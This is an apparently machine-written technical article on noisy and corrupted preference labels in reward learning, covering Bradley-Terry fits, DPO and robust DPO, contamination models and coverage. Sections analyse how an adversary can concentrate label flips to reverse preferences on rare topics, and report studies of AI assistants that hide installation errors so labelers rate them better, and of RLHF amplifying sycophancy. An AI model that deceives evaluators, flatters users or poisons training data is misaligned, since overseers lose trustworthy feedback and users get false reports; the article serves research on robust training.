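# Noisy and corrupted preference labels in reward learning

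## Preference labels and the ways they go wrong

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that use people's choices to estimate what they want. In its most common form, a person called the labeler compares two outputs of an AI system, such as two answers to a question or two short clips of a simulated robot, and marks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label. An algorithm then uses the labels to fit a reward model, a function that gives higher scores to the kinds of output that labelers tend to choose. Chatbot developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

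Some preference labels are wrong because labelers misread a question, hit the wrong key, prefer an answer that only looks thorough, or mislabel on purpose. The damage depends on how these errors arise as well as how many there are, because an algorithm that handles one kind of error may fail on another kind at the same error rate.

### From comparisons to scores

Write x for the prompt (the question or instruction), y₁ and y₂ for two outputs, and r(x, y) for the true reward of an output. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, ties choices to rewards:

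P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The left side is the probability that a labeler picks y₁ over y₂. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which fitted rewards to people's choices between video clips, compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

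To fit a reward model r̂, the algorithm minimises the logistic loss, summed over all labels:

−log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l))

Here y_w is the output labeled the winner and y_l is the loser. Suppose 100 labelers compare the same two answers, A and B, and 80 of them choose A. If d is the difference r̂(A) − r̂(B), the total loss is −80 log σ(d) − 20 log σ(−d). This is smallest when σ(d) = 0.8, which gives d = ln 4, or about 1.39. The labels determine only this difference, so scores of 1.39 and 0 fit exactly as well as 101.39 and 100.

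Real datasets differ from this example. In a typical reward-model dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison, which is far too few to estimate a separate score for every answer. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with a chatbot leaderboard on which 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons. The reward model therefore has to score answers by their features. In the simplest version, r̂(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), where φ is a list of numbers that describes the answer and θ holds the weights to learn. Fitting it is an ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. If a label is wrong, there are no other labels on the same pair to correct it, so only labels on similar pairs can.

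### Direct preference optimization

After fitting the reward model, RLHF trains a policy π(y | x), the probability that the language model produces y in reply to x. Training maximizes the expected reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between π and a reference policy π_ref, usually the same model before preference training. The divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, so a larger β keeps π closer to π_ref.

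Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The policy that maximises this objective has a closed form: π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

where Z(x) is a normalising constant that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

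−log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

This is the same logistic loss, with a scaled log-ratio of probabilities in place of the reward. In the A and B example, a perfect fit with β = 0.1 requires log-ratios that differ by 13.9, so the policy must raise the odds of A against B by a factor of 4¹⁰, about a million, over the reference. Small changes in the labels can therefore cause large changes in the policy.

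Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient of the loss gives a label more weight the more the policy's implied rewards contradict it. A mislabeled pair therefore gets the most weight when the policy already ranks the two outputs correctly. If the policy favours the better output by an implied reward gap of 3, a correct label on that pair has weight 0.05 and a reversed one has weight 0.95.

### What a label can be wrong about

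Most of the theory judges labels against the true reward r, but that alone does not settle which labels are errors. In this literature, error usually means a departure from the probabilities that r implies. A stricter definition would count every label that names the output with the lower reward, which would include 20 of the 100 labels if A really is 1.39 better than B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those 20 labels are expected and are not errors. The fit also depends on them, because if all 100 labelers had chosen A, the loss would keep falling as d grew and there would be no finite answer.

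Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions behind those probabilities. They assume that every output has a fixed true utility, and that each labeler adds a personal deviation to each output's utility and picks the output with the higher total. The difference between the two deviations follows a logistic distribution, independently across comparisons. Under these assumptions, the randomness comes from which labeler makes the comparison, though they add that the same formula can be derived from randomness in the judgement itself.

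*Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers both the Bradley-Terry model and a general preference model that assumes less. The general model has no reward function, only a probability for each pair that one output is preferred to the other. It allows cycles in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. A label can still come from the wrong source under this model, but "the better output" no longer has a meaning that holds across all comparisons.

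### Kinds of label error

Let ℓ be the clean label, which is 1 if it marks y₁ as preferred and 0 if it marks y₂, and let ℓ̃ be the label in the dataset. The probability that ℓ = 1 is p = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). The kinds of error below are ordered from least to most structured.

| Kind | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness within Bradley-Terry | ℓ̃ = ℓ, and ℓ = 1 with probability p | Two summaries are almost equally good and labelers split 55 to 45 |
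| Random flip noise | ℓ̃ ≠ ℓ with probability η, independently, whatever the comparison | A labeler hits the wrong key one time in twenty |
| Comparison-dependent flips | ℓ̃ ≠ ℓ with probability η(x, y₁, y₂) | Labelers mix up long technical answers more often than short ones |
| Systematic bias | ℓ̃ = 1 with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) + b·[f(y₁) − f(y₂)]), for some feature f and strength b | Of two equally good answers, the longer wins 60% of the time |
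| Labeler-specific error | ℓ̃ ≠ ℓ with probability ηⱼ on the labels of labeler j | One member of a team answers at random |
| Adversarial corruption | ℓ̃ is any function of the data and the learning method, up to a limit on the number of changes | A saboteur reverses every label that favours a rival's product |

The last four rows make up non-stochastic label error. The name is loose, since chance still plays a part in three of them, but in all four the errors do not follow one independent random process unaffected by the content or the labeler.

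Random flip noise differs from Bradley-Terry randomness most visibly on clear-cut pairs. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, define it with a flip rate below one half, so that the dataset shows y₁ winning with probability

p̃ = (1 − η)p + η(1 − p)

As the reward gap grows, p approaches 1, but p̃ never exceeds 1 − η. (Chowdhury and colleagues write ε for the flip rate, but η is used here because ε is also the usual symbol for the contamination fraction.) With η = 0.2, the 80 votes for A fall to 68 on average, and a fit that ignores the noise estimates the gap as 0.75 instead of 1.39. Under DPO, the change in the odds falls from a million-fold to about 1,900-fold.

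The model in the 2017 video-clip experiments already allowed for such errors by assuming that labelers answer uniformly at random 10% of the time, since people make some mistakes even when the choice is easy. Half of all random answers agree with the clean label, so this amounts to a flip rate of 5%. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that the original paper did not explain the choice of 10%. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated labelers, has separate settings for the two sources of randomness, one that scales the reward gap and one that flips the finished label. The random-flip model is exact when someone adds the noise on purpose. Under randomized response, a privacy technique that Zhou and colleagues study, the data collector flips each label with probability 1/(1 + e^k) for a privacy parameter k, which is 12% at k = 2.

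Human mistakes have no such guarantee of uniformity. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, call it ungrounded to assume that the chance of an error is independent of the content, and they split labeling into two stages: a clean choice that follows Bradley-Terry, then a flip whose probability depends on the comparison. They model that probability as a logistic function of the answers' lengths, of how predictable the language model finds the text, and of the estimated reward margin. These features take the same value whichever answer the labeler chose. Rearranging the formula for p̃ shows what follows:

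p̃ − ½ = (1 − 2η)(p − ½)

As long as the flip rate on a pair is below one half, the better output still wins most of the votes. But the flips shrink its margin by different amounts on different pairs, so they can distort a reward model that scores all pairs with the same few features.

Systematic bias pushes labels in a consistent direction, so it can reverse a preference. Suppose a concise answer has a true reward 0.5 higher than a padded one. Unbiased labelers choose it 62% of the time. If labelers add a full point for padding, the apparent gap becomes −0.5 and they choose the concise answer only 38% of the time. Random label flips can't cause this reversal at any rate below one half. The biased labels still fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but with reward r + b·f instead of r, where f is the favored feature and b is the weight labelers give it, so a good fit can't show that the labels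 are biased.

Bias can also come from factors that are not visible in the text. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, model the reward as depending on a hidden state s of the labeler, such as distress after hours of unpleasant material, and write the choice probability as σ(r(x, y₁ | s) − r(x, y₂ | s)). The training data average over the states labelers were in. If these states vary independently around a stable preference, they act as extra noise, but if working conditions shift most labelers' choices in the same direction, averaging does not remove the shift. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, so the effect is not yet well established.

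Labeler-specific errors show a pattern that anonymous errors do not, since one person's labels share a cause. Labelers seem to vary a good deal in reliability, and *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) cites human error rates between 12% and 37% from an earlier study. Anyone who knows who gave each label can compare labelers and estimate each one's error rate ηⱼ. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that preference datasets do not reliably include labeler identifiers.

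### Limits on an adversary

Adversarial corruption has no error rate to estimate, so its definition needs a cap on how much the adversary may change. For a fixed dataset of n points, the contamination fraction ε sets this cap, and at most εn points may be corrupt. Two models from robust statistics use this cap but give the adversary quite different powers.

Huber's 1964 model replaces the clean distribution G with a mixture, (1 − ε)G + εB. Each point independently comes from an arbitrary bad distribution B with probability ε. The adversary picks B but never sees the sample. In the strong contamination model, the adversary inspects the finished sample and replaces up to εn points of its choice with arbitrary values. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) uses this model throughout. The oblivious adversary in *The Full Landscape of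 Robust Mean Testing* (2023) falls between these two, since it fixes the positions and replacement values before seeing the data. All of these models assume the worst case, though there may be no actual adversary. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) lists a data curator's mistakes, a misspecified model and deliberate poisoning among the causes of contamination.

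Zhou and colleagues apply Huber's model to labels. Each label comes from its clean distribution with probability 1 − ε (they write α for ε) and from an arbitrary distribution otherwise. With 10,000 comparisons and ε = 0.05, this label model and a strong adversary each corrupt about 500 labels. If 500 of the comparisons concern one rare medical topic, the label model corrupts about 25 of those, while a strong adversary can corrupt all of them.

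Random flip noise is a special case of the label model, in which the bad distribution is the clean one reversed. The model also covers systematic bias, but it can need a large ε to do so. Turning the concise answer's 62% into 38%, for example, requires an ε of at least 0.39. A guarantee that holds only for small ε is therefore of little use against a moderate bias that affects every comparison, even if nobody has tampered with the data.

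The field names contamination models inconsistently. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) say they use a "Huber contamination model of human preferences", but they define an attacker who inspects the dataset and arbitrarily modifies up to εN of its entries, which is strong contamination. Readers of a theorem about "Huber corruption" have to check the definition, because a method that withstands Huber's random mixture may fail against an attacker who chooses which points to corrupt.

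When labels arrive one at a time, the usual limit on corruption is a budget C. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, study a learner that chooses two outputs in each of T rounds and receives a label. An adversary sees the pair and the true label before deciding whether to flip it, and can flip at most C labels in total. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026) instead caps the summed absolute difference between true and observed labels, which equals the number of flips when labels are 0 or 1. A budget of C flips over T labels corresponds to a corrupted fraction ε = C/T. A fixed budget of 100 flips is therefore 10% of 1,000 labels but 0.01% of a million, whereas a fixed fraction allows more flips as the number of labels grows.

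The harm an adversary can do also depends on what it can change. Di and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues assume it can change only the labels. Mandal and colleagues assume it can also change the features of the outputs, as a contributor to an open dataset could by submitting pairs of answers written for the purpose. In the linear reward model, with z for the feature difference φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂), reversing one label changes that label's contribution to the gradient for θ by exactly z. The size of z therefore limits the harm from a single flip, but an attacker who writes the outputs can choose z too.

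### Error and honest disagreement

Two labelers can give opposite labels on the same pair without either making a mistake. Suppose 60% of labelers strongly prefer blunt medical advice, 40% strongly prefer gentle advice, and each labels faithfully according to their own reward function rⱼ. A single reward model fitted to the pooled labels would give blunt advice a reward only ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than gentle advice, a mild preference that no labeler holds. A method that discards the worst-fitting labels would remove the minority's labels first, even though they are accurate.

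Pooling labels from different groups can also produce majority preferences that no reward function matches. If three equal groups rank three answers as ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these labels gives all three answers the same score.

Papers on noisy labels often don't separate labeling errors from disagreement between annotators. Chowdhury and colleagues describe noisy pairs as "incorrect and ambiguous". *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that noise in public preference datasets ranges from slight to nearly 50%, and links it to disagreement over complex or ambiguous prompts. An error rate near 50% would make the labels almost worthless, but the same figure could come from people who hold opposite views and report them accurately. Other research treats such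 variation as information. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's survey of this research cites Plank, who argues that label variation is often signal, and Davani and colleagues, who find that models that preserve individual perspectives can outperform majority votes on subjective tasks.

Whether a preference label is wrong depends on the developer's target. If labelers favor responses that repeat their own opinions, their labels are correct when the aim is to predict what they will choose, but wrong when the aim is accurate answers. The labels are the same either way, so the developer cannot use them to decide which aim is right.

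## Why random errors average out and structured errors do not

Suppose a fifth of the labels in a dataset are wrong. If chance alone determined which ones, a reward model trained on enough labels will still rank outputs correctly, and a developer who knows the error rate can also recover the true reward gaps. If the wrong labels share a cause, the model can stay wrong no matter how many labels it is trained on, and the standard correction for random errors can make the model worse.

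### Random flips shrink gaps but keep their order

Write q for the probability that the dataset shows A beating B, whatever errors it contains. Under random flip noise, the earlier formula for p̃ rearranges to

q = (1 − 2η)p + η

This is a straight line in p with slope 1 − 2η, and it keeps the order of the two answers whenever η is below 0.5. In the earlier example with η = 0.2, the share for A fell from 0.80 to 0.68 and the fitted gap from 1.39 to 0.75.

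Random flips shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones. At the same flip rate, a gap of 0.41 (60% of clean votes) falls to 0.24, while a gap of 2.94 (95%) falls to 1.21. Suppose A beats B by 1.39 and B beats C by 1.39, so that A beats C by 2.77. After the flips, the labels imply gaps of 0.75, 0.75 and 1.18. No three scores can produce those gaps, since the first two should add up to the third. If the clean labels follow Bradley-Terry, a developer with many labels per pair could use this mismatch to detect random flips and estimate η.

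More labels reduce the remaining uncertainty. With 100 labels, the observed share typically differs from 68% by about 5 percentage points, and with 10,000 labels by about half a point. A developer who knows η can then solve for the clean probability, p = (q − η)/(1 − 2η). Because of the noise, this calculation multiplies any sampling error in q by 1/(1 − 2η).

### A loss that cancels the flips on average

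Few real datasets have enough labels on any one pair for this calculation, so the correction has to go into the loss. Let L(w, l) be the DPO loss for the observed winner and loser, and L(l, w) the loss with the two swapped. Chowdhury and colleagues replace the first with

L̂ = [(1 − η)·L(w, l) − η·L(l, w)] / (1 − 2η)

and call the result robust DPO. To check it, let L₊ be the loss that the clean label would give and L₋ the loss from its reverse.

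- With probability 1 − η the label is intact, and L̂ = [(1 − η)L₊ − ηL₋] / (1 − 2η).
- With probability η the label has flipped, and L̂ = [(1 − η)L₋ − ηL₊] / (1 − 2η).

Weighting each line by its probability and adding the results cancels the L₋ terms and leaves [(1 − η)² − η²]·L₊ / (1 − 2η). Since (1 − η)² − η² equals 1 − 2η, the expected value of L̂ is L₊, the loss on clean data. The cancellation does not depend on the form of L, so Chowdhury and colleagues also apply it to reward models and to preference losses other than the logistic one.

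For the logistic loss the correction takes a simpler form. Let d be the fitted gap between the observed winner and loser. Swapping the two raises the loss by exactly d, which turns the formula into

L̂ = L(w, l) − [η/(1 − 2η)]·d

With η = 0.2, the coefficient is one third, so the correction adds one third to the weight with which each label pushes the model toward its observed winner, whether the label is right or wrong. On a pair the model already orders correctly by a gap of 3, the weight of a correct label rises from 0.05 to 0.38 and that of a reversed label from 0.95 to 1.28. The reversed label still has more weight, but intact labels outnumber flipped ones, so on average the update moves in the right direction faster than under ordinary DPO. With 68 votes for A and 32 for B, the corrected loss is smallest at d = 1.39, the true gap.

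An older remedy, conservative DPO, adds the swapped loss where robust DPO subtracts it. This form of label smoothing limits overfitting but shrinks the gap a second time, from 0.75 to 0.44 in the example. A third option is to include the flips in the probability model and minimize −log[(1 − η)σ(d) + ησ(−d)]. The 2017 video-clip experiments in effect did this by assuming 10% of answers were random. Chowdhury and colleagues object that this loss is a biased estimate of the clean one. The bias affects the loss's value but not the location of its minimum, which is also at 1.39 on the same 68 and 32 votes.

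The corrected loss has a weakness too, because its extra term has no lower limit. If a pair has a single label and the network can score that pair freely, the network can lower the loss forever by widening the gap between the two responses' scores. A wider gap also lowers the ordinary DPO loss on such a pair, but never below zero. The analysis of robust DPO avoids the problem by assuming that the network's outputs stay within fixed bounds.

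### What the noise costs

The main guarantee for robust DPO covers log-linear policies, in which the log-probability of an answer is, up to a constant for each prompt, a weighted sum of K features. It assumes random flips at a known rate below one half, and a reference model whose answers vary in every feature direction. Under these assumptions Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the suboptimality gap (the true reward of the best policy minus that of the learned one) is at most of order

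√κ / [γβ(1 − 2η)] · √(K/n)

where n is the number of comparisons. The constant γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the reward gaps that the policies can express. The slope is 0.25 at a gap of 0 and only 0.045 at a gap of 3, because labels on lopsided pairs carry little information about how lopsided they are. The constant κ compares how much the features vary under the policies being judged with how much they vary in the reference model's answers.

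The flip rate η affects the error only through 1 − 2η, the slope of the straight line above. The error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η), and the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)².

| Flip rate η | Error grows by | Labels needed grow by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| 0.10 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 0.20 | 1.67 | 2.78 |
| 0.30 | 2.50 | 6.25 |
| 0.40 | 5.00 | 25 |
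| 0.45 | 10.0 | 100 |

Offsetting moderate rates of random error takes a manageable increase in labels. With 20% random errors, a developer needs slightly less than three times as many labels as with no errors, and a large enough dataset can compensate for any random error rate below one half.

The theorem is less reassuring for real language models. If the sampled answers leave some feature directions uncovered, the bound gains a term that falls only as n^(−1/4). For neural networks it gains a term that does not fall with n at all. Zhou and colleagues criticize the rate in the linear case as suboptimal and the gap for general function classes as non-vanishing. However, the neural-network term remains when η = 0, so it probably reflects the method of proof more than the effect of flipped labels. The assumption that η is known matters more in practice. Chowdhury and colleagues tune η by cross-validation,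 but no choice of η helps if a single rate does not describe the errors.

### The same error rate in one topic

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons, 2,000 of them about medicine, and the better answer in each would win 80% of the votes without labeling errors. In one version of the dataset, a random 20% of the labels flip. In another, all 2,000 medical labels flip and the rest are clean, perhaps because the instructions for that batch reversed the rating scale. Both versions have 20% of their labels flipped, and in both the better answer wins 68% of the votes overall.

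| | Observed share, medical | Observed share, other | Fitted gap, medical | Fitted gap, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All flips in medicine | 0.20 | 0.80 | −1.39 | 1.39 |

In the second dataset, the medical ranking is reversed. Collecting ten times as many labels would only keep the medical share closer to 0.20, so the model would learn the wrong order more reliably.

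Applying the correction with η = 0.2, the true error rate of the whole dataset, gives an implied clean probability of (0.2 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0 for the medical comparisons and (0.8 − 0.2)/0.6 = 1 for the others. No finite gap matches either value, so the corrected loss keeps falling as the medical gap goes to minus infinity and the other gap to plus infinity. The fitted probability therefore approaches 1 for a false ranking in medicine. It also approaches 1 for a true ranking elsewhere, which is far too high, whereas the uncorrected fit matched that probability exactly.

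A simple reward model with one weight for answer quality and no way to tell medical prompts from others would not have this problem. It fits only the pooled share of 0.68, and the correction returns the true gap of 1.39 for both topics. Structured errors do damage when the model is flexible enough to learn where they occur, and large language models can easily distinguish medical prompts from the rest.

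Quality checks based on agreement between labelers also fail here. With random flips, two labelers who see the same pair agree 56% of the time (0.68² + 0.32²). In the second dataset they agree 68% of the time, both in medicine and on other topics, the same rate as with clean labels. A developer who used agreement to choose between the two datasets would pick the one with the reversed topic.

Structured errors need not be this extreme. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk separate two effects that are easy to confuse. Suppose a fraction f of the labels come from people whose working conditions shift their choice probability by δ. The observed probability then moves by f·δ, even if the labels are all independent. With illustrative values of f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47 and the fitted gap moves by 0.12. More labels of the same kind do not reduce this shift.

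Correlation between labelers leaves the average shift unchanged but makes the data worth fewer independent labels. In one illustration, 1,000 labelers work in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster and one label per person. The formula for clustered samples divides 1,000 by 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, which leaves about 48 independent labels. Adding people to the same five clusters hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 5/0.1 = 50, but adding new clusters does. Correlated errors therefore average out if the data come from enough separate sources, but a shift that all the sources share does not.

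### Two worlds with the same labels

In general, no algorithm can find systematically biased labels using only the labels themselves, although the medical example alone does not show this.

Two explanations fit the earlier example, in which a concise answer wins only 38% of the votes against a padded one. In the first, the concise answer's true reward is 0.5 higher, but labelers add a full point for padding. In the second, the padded answer's true reward is 0.5 higher and labelers have no bias. Each label has the same probability in both cases, so an algorithm that sees only labels behaves the same way in both. If it estimates the concise answer's advantage as g, its error is |g − 0.5| in the first case and |g + 0.5| in the second. These errors add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be 0.5 or more.

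Labels biased toward a feature f, such as length, fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with r + b·f in place of the true reward r, where b is the strength of the bias. Random flips are less harmful and leave a sign of error, because the inferred reward gap between responses A and C does not equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Biased labels leave no such inconsistency, so no loss function, network or number of labels can distinguish the bias from a real preference for length. A developer needs other information to do that, such as a set of trusted labels or a reason to think that length should not matter.

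Trimming, which leaves out the labels that a model fits worst, cannot help here because none of the labels are outliers. It can also make the error worse. The labels that fit worst are the 38 in every 100 for the concise answer, and in the first world those labels are correct. Dropping ten of them leaves 28 out of 90, and the apparent advantage of padding grows from 0.5 to 0.8.

*ABC-Align* (2026) simulates structured errors with a biased teacher. The true reward is a weighted sum of 20 random features with weights w\*. The teacher labels pairs through the same Bradley-Terry mechanism but uses weights w\* + μv, where v is a random direction of length 1 and μ sets the strength of the bias. Someone who sees only the teacher's labels can learn w\* + μv very accurately and will find nothing wrong with the fit. If v is at right angles to w\* and μ equals the length of w\* (about 4.5 here), the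 teacher's reward and the true reward rank a quarter of all pairs in opposite order.

The effect of such a bias on a trained policy depends on how it adds up over the answers the model tends to give. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study the tendency to endorse the user's stated beliefs. They show that the direction in which this tendency changes depends on the covariance, under the model before preference training, between endorsing the belief and the learned reward. To a first approximation, the tendency grows if endorsing answers have a higher average learned reward than other answers. Labeling errors that favor agreement on some prompts and disagreement on others could therefore cancel in the policy's overall behavior, though each would still distort the ranking on its own prompts. Errors that mostly favor one direction do not cancel, and even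 a small one can matter. If every endorsing answer gains the 0.12 from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example and β is 0.1, the odds of endorsing rise by a factor of e^1.2, about 3.3.

### The error floor of a single comparison

An adversary who can make only a limited number of changes cannot do as much damage as an unlimited bias, but the same kind of reasoning shows that a minimum error, called the error floor, remains however many labels are collected.

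Suppose 90% of clean labels prefer A to B, which gives a fitted reward gap of 2.20, and an adversary can change 5% of the labels (ε = 0.05). The adversary can lower the observed share to 85% by reversing labels that favor A, or raise it to 95% by reversing labels that favor B. The fitted gap can therefore be anywhere from 1.73 to 2.94.

A developer who observes a share of 0.90 and knows that ε is 0.05 cannot tell whether the true share is 0.85 or 0.95, because the adversary can turn either into 0.90. The reward gaps implied by these two shares differ by 1.21, so any estimate is off by at least 0.60 in one of the two cases. With only 36 labels on this comparison, the standard error of the share is already down to 0.05, the size of the adversary's shift, and more labels reduce only the sampling error.

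The error floor is higher for lopsided comparisons. When the share of votes for one response is near p, shifting it by ε changes the fitted reward gap by about ε/[p(1 − p)]. With ε = 0.05, this change is about 0.2 for an even split and 0.56 at a share of 0.9. At 0.95, the adversary can make the vote unanimous, and the fitted gap has no upper limit. Reversing a ranking, however, is harder for lopsided comparisons because the adversary must move the share past one half. This requires an ε just over 0.4 when the true share is 0.9, but just over 0.02 when it is 0.52.

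How far an adversary can move the gap also depends on the type of adversary. Under Huber's label model, the corrupted labels are chosen at random, so the adversary cannot target the few votes for B. The observed share then stays between 0.855 and 0.905, which means the adversary can still lower the gap to 1.77 but can raise it only to 2.25.

Changing the loss function does not lower this error floor. Zhou and colleagues replace the logistic loss, which is unbounded, with a squared loss on probabilities, so one wrong label can add at most 1 to the total. This limits the influence of a bad label when many comparisons share the same features. But when a single comparison has many labels, both losses exactly fit the observed share of labels favoring each response, so both give the same wrong estimate if that share is wrong.

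### Why coverage matters more when errors are structured

So far the adversary has had to spread its changes over one large pool of identical comparisons. In a real dataset, it can concentrate them on one type of comparison. If that type makes up a fraction m of the n labels, an adversary who can change ε·n labels can corrupt a fraction ε/m of that type's labels. The table shows how this affects a true share of 0.90 when ε = 0.05.

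| Share of the data (m) | Fraction it can corrupt (ε/m) | Lowest observed share | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 12.5% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.41 |

An adversary who controls 5% of the labels can reverse a preference that nine in ten people share on any type of comparison that makes up less than 12.5% of the data. If the type makes up less than about 5.6%, the adversary can make the labels unanimous for the wrong answer.

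Here m measures coverage, which is how well the comparisons in a dataset span the outputs on which the learned reward or policy will be judged. In a linear reward model with one feature for each type of comparison, the shares m are the eigenvalues of the feature covariance matrix, and the smallest eigenvalue is the share of the rarest type. This is why the robust DPO theorem requires the smallest eigenvalue to be positive under the reference model, and why κ appears in its bound.

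Poor coverage is a much more serious problem when flips are targeted than when they are random. With random flips, the sampling error for a type that makes up a share m of the data is proportional to 1/√(m·n), so rare types take longer to learn, but the error still goes to zero as n grows. A targeted adversary causes a shift of ε/m, which stays the same however large n is. Huber's label model is again milder, because it corrupts labels at random. About the same fraction of every type is corrupted, so the error that remains at large n does not depend on m.

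Preference training adds to the difficulty because it moves the policy toward outputs with high learned reward. Those outputs may have been rare in the original comparisons, and a few wrong labels can distort the learned reward most for rare outputs.

### Mistaken beliefs about what happened

Labels can also be wrong because the labeler did not see everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI assistant that installs software by running commands. The installation fails in two runs. In one, the error message is visible, and in the other, the assistant has redirected it so the user never sees it. A user who takes a clean log as a good sign prefers the second run.

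In their model, a labeler sees only observations, forms a belief about what happened, and chooses according to Bradley-Terry, using the expected return (total reward) under that belief. Suppose a working installation is worth 1, a failed one is worth 0, and the labeler thinks a clean log means success 80% of the time. The hidden failure, which leaves a clean log, has an apparent value of 0.8, and the visible failure has an apparent value of 0. With the usual scaling, the labeler prefers the hidden failure 69% of the time, although the two are equally bad.

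Lang and colleagues start from an earlier result that infinitely many comparisons determine the true return up to an added constant when labelers see everything. When labelers see only part of what happens, and each sequence of events always produces the same observations, the same procedure recovers the return that labelers believe each sequence earned. This is the two-worlds problem again, with the error coming from labelers' beliefs instead of a taste for padding. Lang and colleagues prove that if the resulting policy is worse than the best one, it must make its results look better than they are, give up some true return to make a good impression, or both.

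They also find that a developer who knows the labelers' beliefs exactly can sometimes recover the true return, but in other cases no amount of feedback resolves the ambiguity. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) requires only a belief model broad enough to represent the true one, rather than exact knowledge, though ambiguity can remain even then.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes a similar distinction between harmless and harmful mistakes. It considers an agent whose training reward depends on an evaluator's judgement of its answers. Independent random flips have no pattern for the agent to learn. But if the evaluator makes mistakes in training and the way they arise is learnable, every sufficiently capable agent ("robustly capable" in the paper) ends up reporting what the evaluator believes instead of what is true.

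The mistaken belief can also sit with the learning algorithm while every label is sound. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that has to infer the hidden state of the world from observations, using an imperfect model. The labels follow Bradley-Terry on the correct features of each trajectory, but the learner fits them to features computed from its own inaccurate beliefs. Let u be the average distance between the learner's beliefs and the correct ones, and N the number of comparisons. With K reward features and their recommended regularization, and up to logarithmic factors, the error in the reward weights is at most

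C₁·√(K/N) + C₂·√u

The first term is sampling error, which falls as N grows. The second comes from the mistaken beliefs and the regularization they require, and more preference labels do not reduce it. Halving the second term requires a model of the world with a quarter of the belief error.

In ordinary logistic regression, the difference between a label and its predicted probability has an expected value of zero at the true weights, so these differences tend to cancel over many comparisons. The proof shows that when the learner has the wrong features, the expected value is generally not zero, and the leftover errors can accumulate in proportion to N.

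This is an upper bound, so it does not prove that an error of this size must remain. Zolnouri and Cayci ran simulations whose results are consistent with the bound. They generated between 10 and 50,000 comparisons of ten-step trajectories, with five reward features and belief errors from 0.05 to 0.30, and took the median of 100 trials. The error in the weights fell as comparisons were added, and for a given number of comparisons it generally rose with the belief error. The bound's constants are conservative, and the measured errors stayed well below it, so the formula is a better guide to how the two sources of error scale than to how large either will be.

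## Guarantees for reward models: trimming labels and modelling outliers

In the linear reward model, each label pushes the weights θ in the direction of z, the features of the marked winner minus those of the marked loser. The strength of the push is 1 − σ(d) times the length of z, where d is the fitted reward gap between winner and loser, so surprising labels push hardest, as they do under DPO. Methods that protect a reward model from corrupted labels limit either 1 − σ(d) or the influence of z. Trimming drops the labels with the largest 1 − σ(d), and per-label offsets cap it. Filtering and weighting limit the influence of z.

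### What an ordinary fit already withstands

These methods have to beat ordinary logistic regression, which is less fragile than it may seem. Suppose an adversary can reverse up to εn labels but cannot touch the outputs, and no z is longer than L. Since each reversal changes a label's push by exactly z, all of them together change the average push by at most εL. The average loss curves upward by at least γm in every direction, where γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the allowed gaps and m is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix. Reversing labels does not affect this curvature. Sampling error aside, the fitted weights therefore move by at most

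εL / (γm)

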